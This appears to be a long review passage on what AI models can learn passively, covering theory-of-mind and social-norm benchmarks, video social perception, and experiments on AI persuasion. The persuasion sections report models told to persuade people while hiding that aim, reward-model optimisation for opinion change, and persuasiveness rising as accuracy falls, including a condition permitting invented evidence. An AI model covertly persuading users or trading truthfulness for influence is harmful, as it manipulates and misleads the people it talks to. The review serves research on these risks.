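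*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some other measures of similarity rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Larger models have longer embeddings, which leave more room for chance similarities. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a larger model gets more chances at a high score.

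Gröger and colleagues corrected for this in 204 pairs of models by shuffling the captions many times and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correction lowered the correlation between one widely used measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85, and the result also held for video with the larger video models. But the models didn't agree on how far apart the neighbours were. The researchers conclude that models converge on which things are close to which, but not on a common overall geometry.

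That conclusion is still in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can remove real similarity when it is applied to the best match among layers, so overall convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures of neighbours and of overall similarity also differ in what they compare, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random, untrained parameters were more alike than trained ones (0.864 compared with 0.612). Some of the similarity between models must therefore come from their common design rather than from learning about the world.

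For a passive learner, successful matching is better evidence than any of these scores. The ten-category experiments show that text and images sometimes share enough structure to be matched. But if only the neighbours are the same across models, methods that compare exact distances will probably work poorly with larger vocabularies.

### A translation that nobody can check

In all of these experiments, researchers could check the answers because they already knew them. In 2020, Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, considered a case where nobody knows the answers. A language model is trained on a lot of English and Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*, but there are no translations and nobody speaks both. The model might become fluent in both languages and in some sense know what Klingon sentences mean, but it isn't clear how anyone could train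 it to explain them.

Human feedback wouldn't work, because a person who doesn't know Klingon can't judge which of two translations is better. Having two models debate the translation in front of a judge might not help either, because the evidence on whether "qapla" means "great success" or "minor success" is spread thinly over many passages, none of which the judge can read. Asking the model to complete a sentence such as "Researchers concluded that this phrase means" would at best produce a prediction of what researchers would conclude.

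Christiano tentatively suggested judging an explanation, such as a dictionary, by whether it helps a person predict what comes next in a Klingon text. This test would catch many errors, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that a translation can fit all the available statistics and still be wrong. Two beings could even talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

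## Understanding people: results from text and from video

A learner that translates a sentence correctly may still not know why somebody said it. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or feels. Social understanding also includes knowing a group's norms, such as whether people mind when somebody sings on a bus. A learner could be much better at one than at the other, because theory of mind concerns a particular person at a particular moment and norms concern what most people think.

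### Maxi and the chocolate

In a test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. The person being tested has to say where Maxi will look for it when he comes back.

Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, because he didn't see his mother move the chocolate to the green one. Young children tend to say he will look in the green one, and they start to get the answer right between about four and six. To do so, they have to keep track of both where the chocolate is and where Maxi thinks it is. Psychologists call this a false-belief test.

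A language model might pass the test without doing any of this. The test is famous, so the training text probably contains many versions of it with the answer. A model could also follow a simple rule, such as naming the place where the object started.

Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 got 93 percent of questions about false beliefs right, which *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes as comparable to a nine-year-old. The same year, Tomer Ullman changed a few words in the test stories. In one story, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but did not account for changes like this one, which removed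 the false belief. This shows that passing the original test didn't require a notion of belief, though it doesn't prove that the model had none.

Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, was much stricter. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, each with eight versions of a story, including some in which the character knew the truth. To solve a task, a model had to correctly answer all 16 questions about its eight versions. GPT-3.5 solved 20 percent of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about as many as a six-year-old.

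The drop from 93 to 20 percent exaggerates the difference in accuracy on individual questions. If a model's mistakes were independent, it could solve 20 percent of the tasks by answering about 90 percent of the questions correctly, since 0.90^16 ≈ 0.19. GPT-4 would have needed about 98 percent to get its score.

Other tests from 2024 gave mixed results. James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tests and outperformed them at understanding irony. On ToMBench, which covers eight kinds of task in English and Chinese, GPT-4 scored about ten points below the human average of 85.4 percent.

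Some evidence also comes from the models' internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues fitted simple formulas to these states in two small models as they processed false-belief stories. One formula could recover what the character believed and another what was true, so the models represented the two separately. These representations were more reliable in larger models and in models post-trained on instructions, so passive text may not fully explain them.

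### Beliefs about beliefs

Researchers made the tests harder by asking about beliefs about other people's beliefs, for example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" But if all four watched somebody move the cake and knew the others were watching, the answer is simply where the cake is.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts how many different events a question depends on. Suppose Amy and Ben both see the cake go into the fridge. Ben leaves the room and Amy moves the cake to a shelf. Amy now thinks the cake is on the shelf, because she put it there, but she thinks Ben thinks it is in the fridge, because she knows he last saw it there. The question of where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is involves two beliefs that rest on two different events, so it really is two levels deep.

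By this standard, only 3 of the 120 deepest questions in an earlier benchmark called Hi-ToM really involved four levels. For 85 percent of them, the answer was the same as the answer to a shorter question or the object's true location. You and colleagues wrote new stories in which every level depends on a different event, and asked four recent models for the answers directly:

| Levels of belief | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
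|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

People found the questions hard too. They got 33.3 percent right overall and only 6.7 percent at four levels. But this was a small pilot with three stories, and the participants couldn't reread a story while answering, whereas the models could access the whole text.

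The models' failures seem to come more from processing than from missing information. When asked to reason step by step, the models averaged 55 percent on the written narratives. You and colleagues then had each model list the events in a story, along with who saw each one and who knew that they had seen it, and used an ordinary computer program to work out the answer from the list. The average rose to 77 percent, and GPT-6 Sol reached 90 percent at five levels. The models had evidently understood most of what happened but combined it poorly. These higher scores may somewhat overstate the models' understanding, because the program applies the same rule that You and colleagues used to define the correct answers.

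Few conversations require anyone to track five levels of belief, so these scores are a poor measure of everyday competence. *CogToM* (2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on a wider range of tasks (46 kinds) and also found that performance varied greatly from one kind to another.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

Language models do better on norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, reading and flirting, with 15 settings, such as a church, a bus and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. They also happened to have 555 American participants, each of whom rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

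They asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating of every scenario. Its estimates explained 89 percent of the variation in the real averages and missed them by 0.68 points on average. All 555 people gave ratings that were further off. Of three later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the average than 99.5 percent of people, GPT-5 closer than 99.1 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 closer than 98.0 percent.

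The comparison isn't quite fair to the humans. The models had to predict an average and could use decimals, while the people gave their own opinions in whole numbers. Rounding the models' estimates changes little, since GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 people. The difference in the task matters more, because someone who knows that most people disapprove of dogs in bars, but likes them there herself, counts as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are largely estimating a shared standard, which is plausible, but they agree that a better study would give people and models the same task.

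The models' errors were also correlated, at between 0.29 and 0.60, so when one model overestimated how acceptable something was, the others tended to do so too. All four rated mumbling at the movies as much less acceptable than people did, perhaps because the word usually sounds negative, even though mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. All four also overestimated how acceptable it is to kiss at the movies. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films romanticize it and rarely mention the people sitting behind.

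That would be a weakness of the data, and more computation wouldn't fix it. A passive learner knows a norm through what people chose to write about it, and people seldom write about unremarkable behaviour.

Strimling and colleagues conclude that statistical learning from language alone can produce this knowledge. Their result is good evidence that text contains a lot of it, but the models they tested had also learned from images and been through post-training. Post-training on human judgements could easily teach a model something about what people find appropriate.

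### An average is easier to predict than a person

Predicting the average opinion is a different skill from reading an individual, and the same data show how different. The averages had a median standard error of 0.32, with about 40 ratings per scenario. The standard deviation of the individual ratings was therefore typically about

0.32 × √40 ≈ 2.0 points.

If the ratings follow a rough bell curve, a person's rating typically differs from the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.6 points. A model that knew every average exactly would still be wrong by about 1.6 points when guessing a randomly chosen person's rating. Some of that error comes from people misreading questions or answering carelessly, and some comes from real disagreement.

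Text is well suited to learning the average view of something like crying on a bus, because thousands of writers mention it and their individual quirks mostly cancel out. To predict a particular stranger's view more accurately than the average does, the learner needs evidence about that stranger, such as their age, earlier remarks or facial expression. A model can use such evidence if somebody supplies it, but the norms study included none, so its results don't show how well the models would have used it.

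### Judging three seconds of video

Much of the evidence about individuals is visible, which should favour a learner with video. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 250 three-second clips of people doing everyday things. Participants had rated physical features, such as how far apart the people were, and social ones, such as whether they were acting together, whether they were communicating, and how pleasant or intense the scene was. Four other participants had watched the clips in a brain scanner.

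Garcia and colleagues compared these data with more than 350 models. For each model, they used 200 clips to fit a formula that predicted the human ratings from the model's internal numbers, then tested it on the other 50. The image and video models processed the clips themselves, while the language models received one-sentence descriptions by people who had watched the clips.

A language model best predicted every social rating, and an image model best predicted every physical feature. In the brain data, however, no region was matched best by a language model. Video models were the best match, on average, for several regions that respond to moving bodies and social interaction, although the match was still far from complete.

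The language models worked from descriptions written by a person who had already watched each clip and picked out what mattered, following instructions to describe the "actions and interactions" of the people in it. Their results therefore don't show that they understand the clips better than video models do. If the description contains the word "talking", the model has little left to infer about whether anyone is communicating. Shuffling the words made no significant difference to most ratings, so the language models were probably relying on which words were there rather than on sentence structure. The results do show that a single sentence can contain much of what people notice in a social scene.

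### Teaching a video model what people notice

Video models may fail because they never extract the social information, or because they extract it but give it too little weight. Garcia and Isik (2025) investigated this in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*. They collected 49,484 similarity judgements by showing 245 people sets of three clips from the same collection and asking which clip was the odd one out.

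They then measured how well each model's similarities matched the human ones. Because human judgements are noisy, even a perfect model could expect a score of only about 0.213:

| Model | Match with human judgements (R²) |
|---|---|
| Best language model, using captions | 0.134 |
| Best video model without extra training | 0.124 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.086 |
| V-JEPA 2 after training on human judgements | 0.172 |
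| V-JEPA 2.1, small version | 0.058 |
| The same after training on caption similarities | 0.123 |
| The same after training on human judgements | 0.165 |

V-JEPA 2 is the closest of these to a purely passive learner. It learned by predicting missing parts of about a million hours of video, without labels or text. That is about 400 times as much video as the head-camera recordings from 48 children, but V-JEPA 2 on its own matched people poorly.

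The extra training changed less than 2 percent of the model's parameters and used judgements of only 200 clips. Garcia and Isik think so little training could work only because the model already contained the relevant information. A test on different material, cartoons in which simple shapes chase or help each other, supports their view. The small version's accuracy at classifying the interactions rose from 55 to 81 percent, close to the rate at which people agree with one another.

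They also argue that the model learned more than what captions say, because training on caption similarities worked less well. But caption training still doubled the small version's score, so captions probably account for a good part of the improvement. The rest seems to come from things that people see but don't write down. After training on human judgements, the model gave more weight to faces, gaze and hands. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) reports a related gap in most vision models, which poorly represent where bodies are in three dimensions and which way they face.

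A passive learner wouldn't have 245 people's judgments about which clips are alike. Captions and commentary might substitute for those judgments, but these experiments suggest that video alone doesn't show a learner which details matter to people.

### Longer scenes with sound

Multimodal models, which process text together with images, video or sound, can answer questions about whole scenes. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SocialReasonBench*, took 532 scenes from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game in which the player's choices change the story. The game's own records therefore show what would have happened if a character had acted differently. Each question came with a clip of about a minute and a half, a written description of the situation and six possible answers. These are some of the results:

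| Question | People | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the character intend? | 93% | 84% | 85% |
| What does the character feel? | 91% | 70% | 77% |
| How has the relationship changed? | 89% | 83% | 55% |
| What led to this outcome? | 86% | 71% | 56% |
| What if they had chosen differently? | 88% | 62% | 50% |

Across all the questions, including two kinds not in the table, people answered about 89 percent correctly and Gemini 3 Pro about 73 percent. Gemini models had helped write the questions, which may have given Gemini 3 Pro an advantage.

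GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was given only 32 still pictures from each clip and no sound, yet it did as well as Gemini 3 Pro on questions about intentions and better on those about feelings. Either a few stills are enough for such questions, or a model can answer many of them from the written description and general knowledge of how people behave.

Other tests also find that models judge mood better than they judge what someone is thinking. *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (2026) compared models' moment-by-moment ratings of three short cartoons with people's. Agreement was generally stronger on how positive or negative a scene was than on the characters' mental states. A follow-up study, *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026), reported that for *Despicable Me*, the mental-state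 ratings from Google's Gemma 3 tended to go down when people's went up.

All of these models learned from huge amounts of text, but none of these studies trained the same model with and without it, so we don't know how much text pretraining contributed to what the models do well. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) notes that models do much worse on mental-state questions when answering from video alone, which suggests that they rely heavily on written information. But Garcia and colleagues found that image models trained with captions predicted social ratings no better than image models trained without them. Text may supply most of the models' knowledge of why people do things, while the models still struggle to pick out the details in a scene that would let them apply it.

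### Motives on the page and on the screen

Garcia and Isik think captions started with an advantage over video because a sentence can state motives and relationships that footage may not show. For example, a novelist can write that a woman laughed at her boss's joke because she wanted a promotion, while a film of the same moment shows only that she laughed. A caption can also distinguish "friends boxing for fun" from "strangers fighting angrily", even if the movements look much the same.

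Text also takes far less computing power to process. "Friends boxing for fun" is about five tokens, while a three-second clip is about 900 in Gemini, so a learner with limited computing power can read about many more motives than it can see in video.

Text records what people say about motives, and people are often mistaken or dishonest about motives, including their own. Writers also leave out much of what a witness would notice. "Fine" in an email may mean agreement or resentment, but a video of someone saying it would also capture their tone, a pause before the word or a glance towards the door.

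The studies give this reply a little support. When Huang and colleagues removed the sound from their clips, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by about 6 percent, with the largest falls on feelings and causes. For example, if a character stood in a friendly way while making a threat, the model tended to judge by the posture. But muting a clip removes both words and tone, and a transcript would have restored the words. Garcia and Isik's evidence is more direct. After training on human judgements, their small video model explained 4 percent of the variation in those judgements that the best caption model could not, up from 2 percent before. Their three-second clips leave little time for tone or timing to matter, so longer recordings might show a bigger difference.

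A passive learner can use both text and video. Films come with scripts and reviews, and people explain in interviews what they were thinking during moments caught on camera. The learner could use this material to link a visible hesitation to a stated motive, if it can work out which explanation belongs to which scene.

### From test questions to live interaction

A false-belief story contains all the information the reader needs, and the question makes it clear that somebody's belief matters. In a conversation, the speaker has to notice, without being told, that the other person has misunderstood, and then respond. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls predicting a mental state in words literal theory of mind, and acting accordingly functional theory of mind. A model with literal theory of mind doesn't always have functional theory of mind.

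Games can test whether models act on their predictions. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and models played an employee who chose in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's expectations, but the human players thought it was a person. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less.

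Those three models all earned more when they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own, and GPT-4.1 then matched people. Its predictions were better than chance, so it may have had a skill it wasn't using before. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, so their higher earnings must have had another cause. They may have become harder to exploit, since groups that changed their choices more often also tended to earn more.

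In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 played opponents that differed in how far ahead they reasoned about the player. It adjusted to each of them and did better than people did. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can use its understanding of an opponent during an interaction, but it doesn't show what passive learning alone can achieve, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5 to reason, and the model could see the result of every earlier round. The opponents were also programs with fixed strategies. A conversation allows far more than three moves, and the other person rarely says how well the last one worked.

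## How language models acquire persuasive skill

Text is full of attempts to change people's minds, but it seldom shows whether they succeeded. A newspaper prints an editorial without recording which readers it persuaded, and someone who loses an argument online often stops replying. *Changing Views* (2019) points out that there is no direct way to tell which arguments worked unless the person who changed their mind says so.

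### Records of successful arguments

ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, is an exception. Someone posts an opinion, gives their reasons in at least 500 characters and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster answers it with a Greek delta (Δ) and explains how and why. The forum opened in January 2013 and had more than 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023).

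Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, analysed about 20,000 discussions from the forum's first 32 months, with 1.26 million posts and replies. Although posters there ask for counterarguments, about 70 percent of those in the busier discussions didn't change their minds.

To find out what successful replies have in common, the researchers paired each one with a similarly worded unsuccessful reply to the same post. They then trained a simple statistical model on 3,456 pairs to pick the successful reply, and tested it on 807 new pairs. Always choosing the longer reply was right about 60 percent of the time. A model that measured how much each reply's wording overlapped with the original post was right 65.1 percent of the time, and did about as well when the researchers cut both replies to the same length.

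Successful replies tended to use different content words from the post, perhaps because they introduced new information, but to use common words such as "the" and "of" much as the post did. They also used calmer language and included more links to evidence.

Later models focus more on the exchange between the challenger and the poster. *Attentive Interaction Model* (2018), for example, is designed to represent how a challenger's argument bears on the particular reasons the poster gave. But these models only evaluate arguments that people have already written, which is easier than writing a good one.

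### Why success rates can mislead

Suppose that ChangeMyView has two kinds of poster. Open-minded ones award a delta to 40 percent of replies and stubborn ones to 10 percent. Evidence raises both rates by 2 percentage points. But people mostly look for evidence when the poster seems willing to listen, so open-minded posters receive 800 of the 1,000 replies with evidence and only 200 of the 1,000 without it.

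| | Replies with evidence | Replies without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| To open-minded posters | 336 of 800 succeed (42%) | 80 of 200 succeed (40%) |
| To stubborn posters | 24 of 200 succeed (12%) | 80 of 800 succeed (10%) |
| All | 360 of 1,000 succeed (36%) | 160 of 1,000 succeed (16%) |

A learner that sees only the bottom row would conclude that evidence adds 20 percentage points, ten times its real effect. Statisticians call this confounding: a third factor, the poster's open-mindedness, influences both the kind of reply and its success. Neither a billion more replies of the same kind nor a faster computer would change the totals of 36 and 16 percent.

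The learner could avoid the mistake by comparing only replies to the same kind of poster, but the two kinds seem hard to tell apart. When Tan and colleagues showed people two posts and asked which author was open to persuasion, the participants did no better than chance. A model trained on the task had an AUC of 0.54, which means that given a random poster who changed their mind and a random one who didn't, it would rate the first as more persuadable only 54 percent of the time.

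Their paired comparisons partly solve the problem, since both replies go to the same person. But the people who write the replies still differ. Someone who includes links may also know the subject better or write more clearly. Timing matters too, because the first two challengers in a discussion were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. Tan and colleagues therefore say they don't claim that any of these patterns are causal.

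### Learning to experiment by watching experiments

An experiment would settle the question. If a coin toss decided which replies included evidence, each group of 1,000 would contain about 500 open-minded posters and 500 stubborn ones. The success rates would then be 27 and 25 percent, showing the true difference of 2 points. A passive learner can't run such an experiment, but it can read about experiments that people have run.

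In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a learner could pick up the skill of experimenting from such records. They built a simple world with five quantities and changed which ones influenced which in every round. An expert program first altered each quantity in turn to find its effects, then used the results to make a chosen quantity as large as possible. The researchers trained the learner only to predict the expert's next action in recordings of these rounds.

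In the test rounds, the learner had to act for itself, and D now influenced E, which it had never done in the recordings, even indirectly. The learner ran the experiments, discovered the new link and used it, with results close to the best possible. Its choices matched the ideal strategy better than they matched simpler rules, including ones based on correlations. It had therefore learned a method for finding causes that worked even for a cause it had never seen.

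They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. Training it on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a 65th of the computation used to train Llama 3 405B. The model played a game in which either the colour, shape or texture of an object determined whether picking it up earned a reward, but the model wasn't told which. It could test a property by changing an object to make it stand out in that property, then checking whether that property determined the reward.

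Researchers gave the language model Chinchilla four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could then solve games in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning. The researchers had also selected examples that worked well, so the model had some human help. Still, Chinchilla had no post-training, so this is unusually direct evidence of what a model can learn passively from text.

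Explanations can help even when the data are completely confounded. In another test, the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture, so learners couldn't tell from the object alone which feature mattered. When learners also had to predict explanations that mentioned only shape, they later chose objects by shape. This is encouraging for learning from ChangeMyView, where posters have to explain why they changed their minds. But the test's explanations were always correct, and people can be wrong about what persuaded them.

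A passive learner could use these results by reading reports of experiments on persuasion, in which researchers or campaigns randomly chose who received which message. It could also learn to treat a conversation as an experiment, by trying an argument, watching the response and adjusting. That would be much harder than the games, because a conversation offers only a few attempts, and a listener who politely says "good point" may not have changed their mind.

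Lampinen and colleagues caution that their results apply only to a learner that has data in which somebody else experiments and that can act once training is over. They expect models that also learn from their own actions to develop more reliable strategies than purely passive ones.

### Measuring persuasion in 91,000 conversations

In 2025, *Science* published the largest experiment on what makes language models persuasive, by Hackenburg and colleagues. Across three studies, 42,357 adults in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times, as some participated more than once. They discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models.

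Participants answered the same three questions about the position before and after the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model had instructions to persuade them without revealing this aim. Conversations lasted nine minutes and seven turns on average. In the later studies, the control group talked to GPT-4o about harmless subjects such as cats or office work.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a model, a position for it to argue and a style of argument, so differences between people can't explain the average results, whereas they could on ChangeMyView. When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

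A single 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. The message therefore had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect, even though the model wrote it without seeing how the reader responded.

### What more pretraining adds

The estimate that ten times the pretraining computation adds 1.59 points comes from all 17 models that had no special training in persuasion. Some were commercial assistants, which their developers had post-trained in different and mostly undisclosed ways. Among those assistants alone, the estimated gain was only 0.32 points, and the true gain could easily be zero. For example, GPT-4o's March 2025 version moved opinions by 11.76 points, while Grok-3, which probably used about 12 times as much computation, moved them by 9.05.

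Hackenburg and colleagues also gave open models of different sizes the same post-training, to separate its effect from that of pretraining. Among these models, ten times the computation added 1.83 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.42 to 2.25.

That sounds small, but it adds up. The largest of these models, Llama 3 405B, used about 5,000 times as much pretraining computation as the smallest, which had half a billion parameters. At 1.83 points for each factor of ten, this corresponds to

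1.83 × log₁₀(5,000) ≈ 6.8 points.

This is the study's best evidence that models learn to persuade partly from passive text, because these models all had the same later training and differed mainly in how much they had learned before it.

However, even these "base" models were not purely passive learners, because each had trained on 100,000 ChatGPT-generated conversations from the UltraChat dataset. The researchers had removed refusals and remarks such as "As an AI language model" from these conversations, which contained at most 211 million tokens, less than a 70,000th of what Llama 3 405B processed in pretraining. Although the conversations weren't chosen to teach persuasion, they taught the models to answer like an assistant, which ChatGPT had learned to do partly from human feedback.

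All the models trained on the same UltraChat conversations, so this training can't easily explain why the larger ones were more persuasive. But it may have contributed to how persuasive each model was. The study can't show how well the models would have done without it, or whether they could have held a useful conversation.

### Copying successful conversations

An obvious way to make a model more persuasive is to train it on conversations that persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues took the conversations recorded in their first study and discarded those from the six weakest models. For each remaining conversation, they predicted the participant's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue and personal details such as age, education and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which opinions moved furthest beyond this prediction.

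They then trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters to imitate about 9,000 of these conversations, going through them three times. The models became only 0.26 points more persuasive, a difference that could well be due to chance.

One likely reason is that a large change of opinion is weak evidence of a good argument. Some people are easier to persuade than their age or party would suggest, some read more carefully than others, and some put the slider in a slightly different place the second time even if their opinion hasn't changed.

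Suppose that differences in the quality of conversations shift opinions with a standard deviation of 3 points, and everything else the researchers couldn't predict does so with a standard deviation of 15. The total standard deviation is then √(3² + 15²) ≈ 15.3. The top quarter of a bell curve lies 1.27 standard deviations above the average, so the selected conversations would look 19.4 points better than average. But quality accounts for only 9/234 of the variance, so they would really be better by only about

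19.4 × 9/234 ≈ 0.75 points.

These numbers are invented, but any learner that copied whatever seemed to work would have the same problem, including one trained on replies with deltas. A model could also copy the wrong features of a good conversation, or it might already argue much like the examples and gain little from them.

### Learning from measured changes of opinion

Another method did much better. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, a model that predicts how good an output is. It learned to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion, using 56,283 successful and unsuccessful conversations from the first study.

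Researchers cut each conversation off at different points and trained the model to predict the final effect from what people had said so far. To stop the model from relying on accidental patterns, they also trained it to predict the participant's next message, whether the participant gave the latest reply a thumbs up, and how the participant later rated the conversation.

In new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies to each message from the participant, who received only the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of the two Llama models by an average of 2.32 points, from 7.3. Each tenfold increase in pretraining computation adds 1.83 points, so a similar gain from pretraining would take about 19 times as much computation.

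The smaller Llama model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had probably used about 50 times as much pretraining computation. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But the small model relied on a version of GPT-4o to choose its replies, and someone first had to collect tens of thousands of conversations with measured results.

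Commercial assistants gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their replies were more alike, which gave the reward model less to choose from. Even a perfect judge picking the best of 12 replies would gain about 1.6 standard deviations in quality, which is a small amount if the replies hardly differ.

### Imitation and feedback as tests of passive learning

The reward model also learned from passive data, so the results don't show that passive learning failed and feedback succeeded. It trained on finished conversations, so it couldn't choose which arguments to try. It later selected replies during live conversations, but the researchers didn't describe any further training on how those conversations went.

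The reward model was trained on both successful and failed conversations, with a measurement of how far each person's opinion had moved, while the imitating models were trained only on successful ones. The reward model could therefore learn what distinguishes a good reply from a bad one. An imitating model may copy a habit that is just as common in failed conversations.

However, the reward model also had about six times as many conversations and started from a more capable model than the smaller Llama. It could compare 12 replies before each turn, while an imitating model produced only one. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test which of these differences mattered most, so their results don't rule out learning from recordings of successful persuasion.

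The recordings were also unusually good. Participants rated their opinion out of 100 before and after an argument, which people rarely do in ordinary text. The first study randomized which style of argument each participant received, and a language model's choice among likely replies is also partly random. The model's only information about the participants came from the researchers or the participants themselves, so there was less room for the kind of confounding that affects ChangeMyView.

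The results therefore suggest that a passive learner could improve a great deal if it had the right kind of recordings. Published experiments might provide some of what it needs. For instance, a model that reads Hackenburg and colleagues' paper can learn which style worked best in 91,000 conversations without taking part in any, although people first had to hold those conversations and measure their effects.

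A learner might also practise on a simulated audience. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters to persuade another language model. The trained model also became better at persuading models from other families, which suggests that it hadn't merely learned to exploit a weakness in one listener. It was still less persuasive than frontier models.

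Practice with a simulated listener can't reveal anything about people that the listener doesn't already represent. It could help a learner use what it has already learned, but would require more computation. If the listener has learned a mistaken idea of what persuades people, the persuader will learn to exploit that mistake. The experiment didn't test the persuader on humans.

### Facts worked better than personal details

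Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether models persuade people better when given information about them. Depending on the study, the model or the reward model received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons they gave for it, sometimes with details such as age, party and trust in AI. On average this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point.

This favors a passive learner, which can more easily learn what persuades people in general than what will persuade a particular stranger. But the comparison measures only the value of information supplied in advance. A model without that information could still respond to what the participant said during the conversation.

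The choice of strategy mattered more. Some models were instructed only to be as persuasive as they could, and others to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values or use another established technique. The most effective instruction was to present new facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Appealing to moral values and asking about people's views at length before arguing were both less effective than the basic instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these methods may still work better when a person uses them.

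A prompt doesn't train the model, so the model must already have had the facts and the ability to use them in an argument. But researchers wrote the instructions and found out which one worked. The models given only the basic instruction either hadn't learned that more facts would help or had learned this but didn't act on it, perhaps because training encourages assistants to be brief.

This matches the ChangeMyView records, in which successful replies contained more links. A correlation in passive data can therefore be a useful clue even when it can't establish a cause.

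Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested. But the instructions also differed in other ways, so adding a claim to an otherwise identical conversation might have a smaller effect.

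The reward model's success also seems to have depended on more than the number of facts. It increased the number of claims the Llama models made by only 1.15 per conversation, which, at 0.30 points per claim, would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The rest may have come from choosing better facts, or from qualities such as tone and timing.

### More persuasive and less accurate

The models made 466,769 checkable claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each one for accuracy and scored 81 percent of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84).

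Accuracy usually fell when models became more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10. At roughly those rates, a participant would hear about twice as many true claims but more than four times as many false ones.

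Post-training had similar effects. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims in the Llama models by 2.22 percentage points. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 12.53 points lower than for the less persuasive August 2024 version. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations raised the share by 4.89 points but hardly made them more persuasive.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B that it could invent evidence, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims weren't more persuasive either, once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A more likely explanation for them is that a model that has to produce many relevant facts quickly runs out of ones it can reproduce reliably. The reward model was trained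 to predict changes of opinion, and participants can't check much in a nine-minute conversation, so this training didn't directly teach it to penalize false claims.

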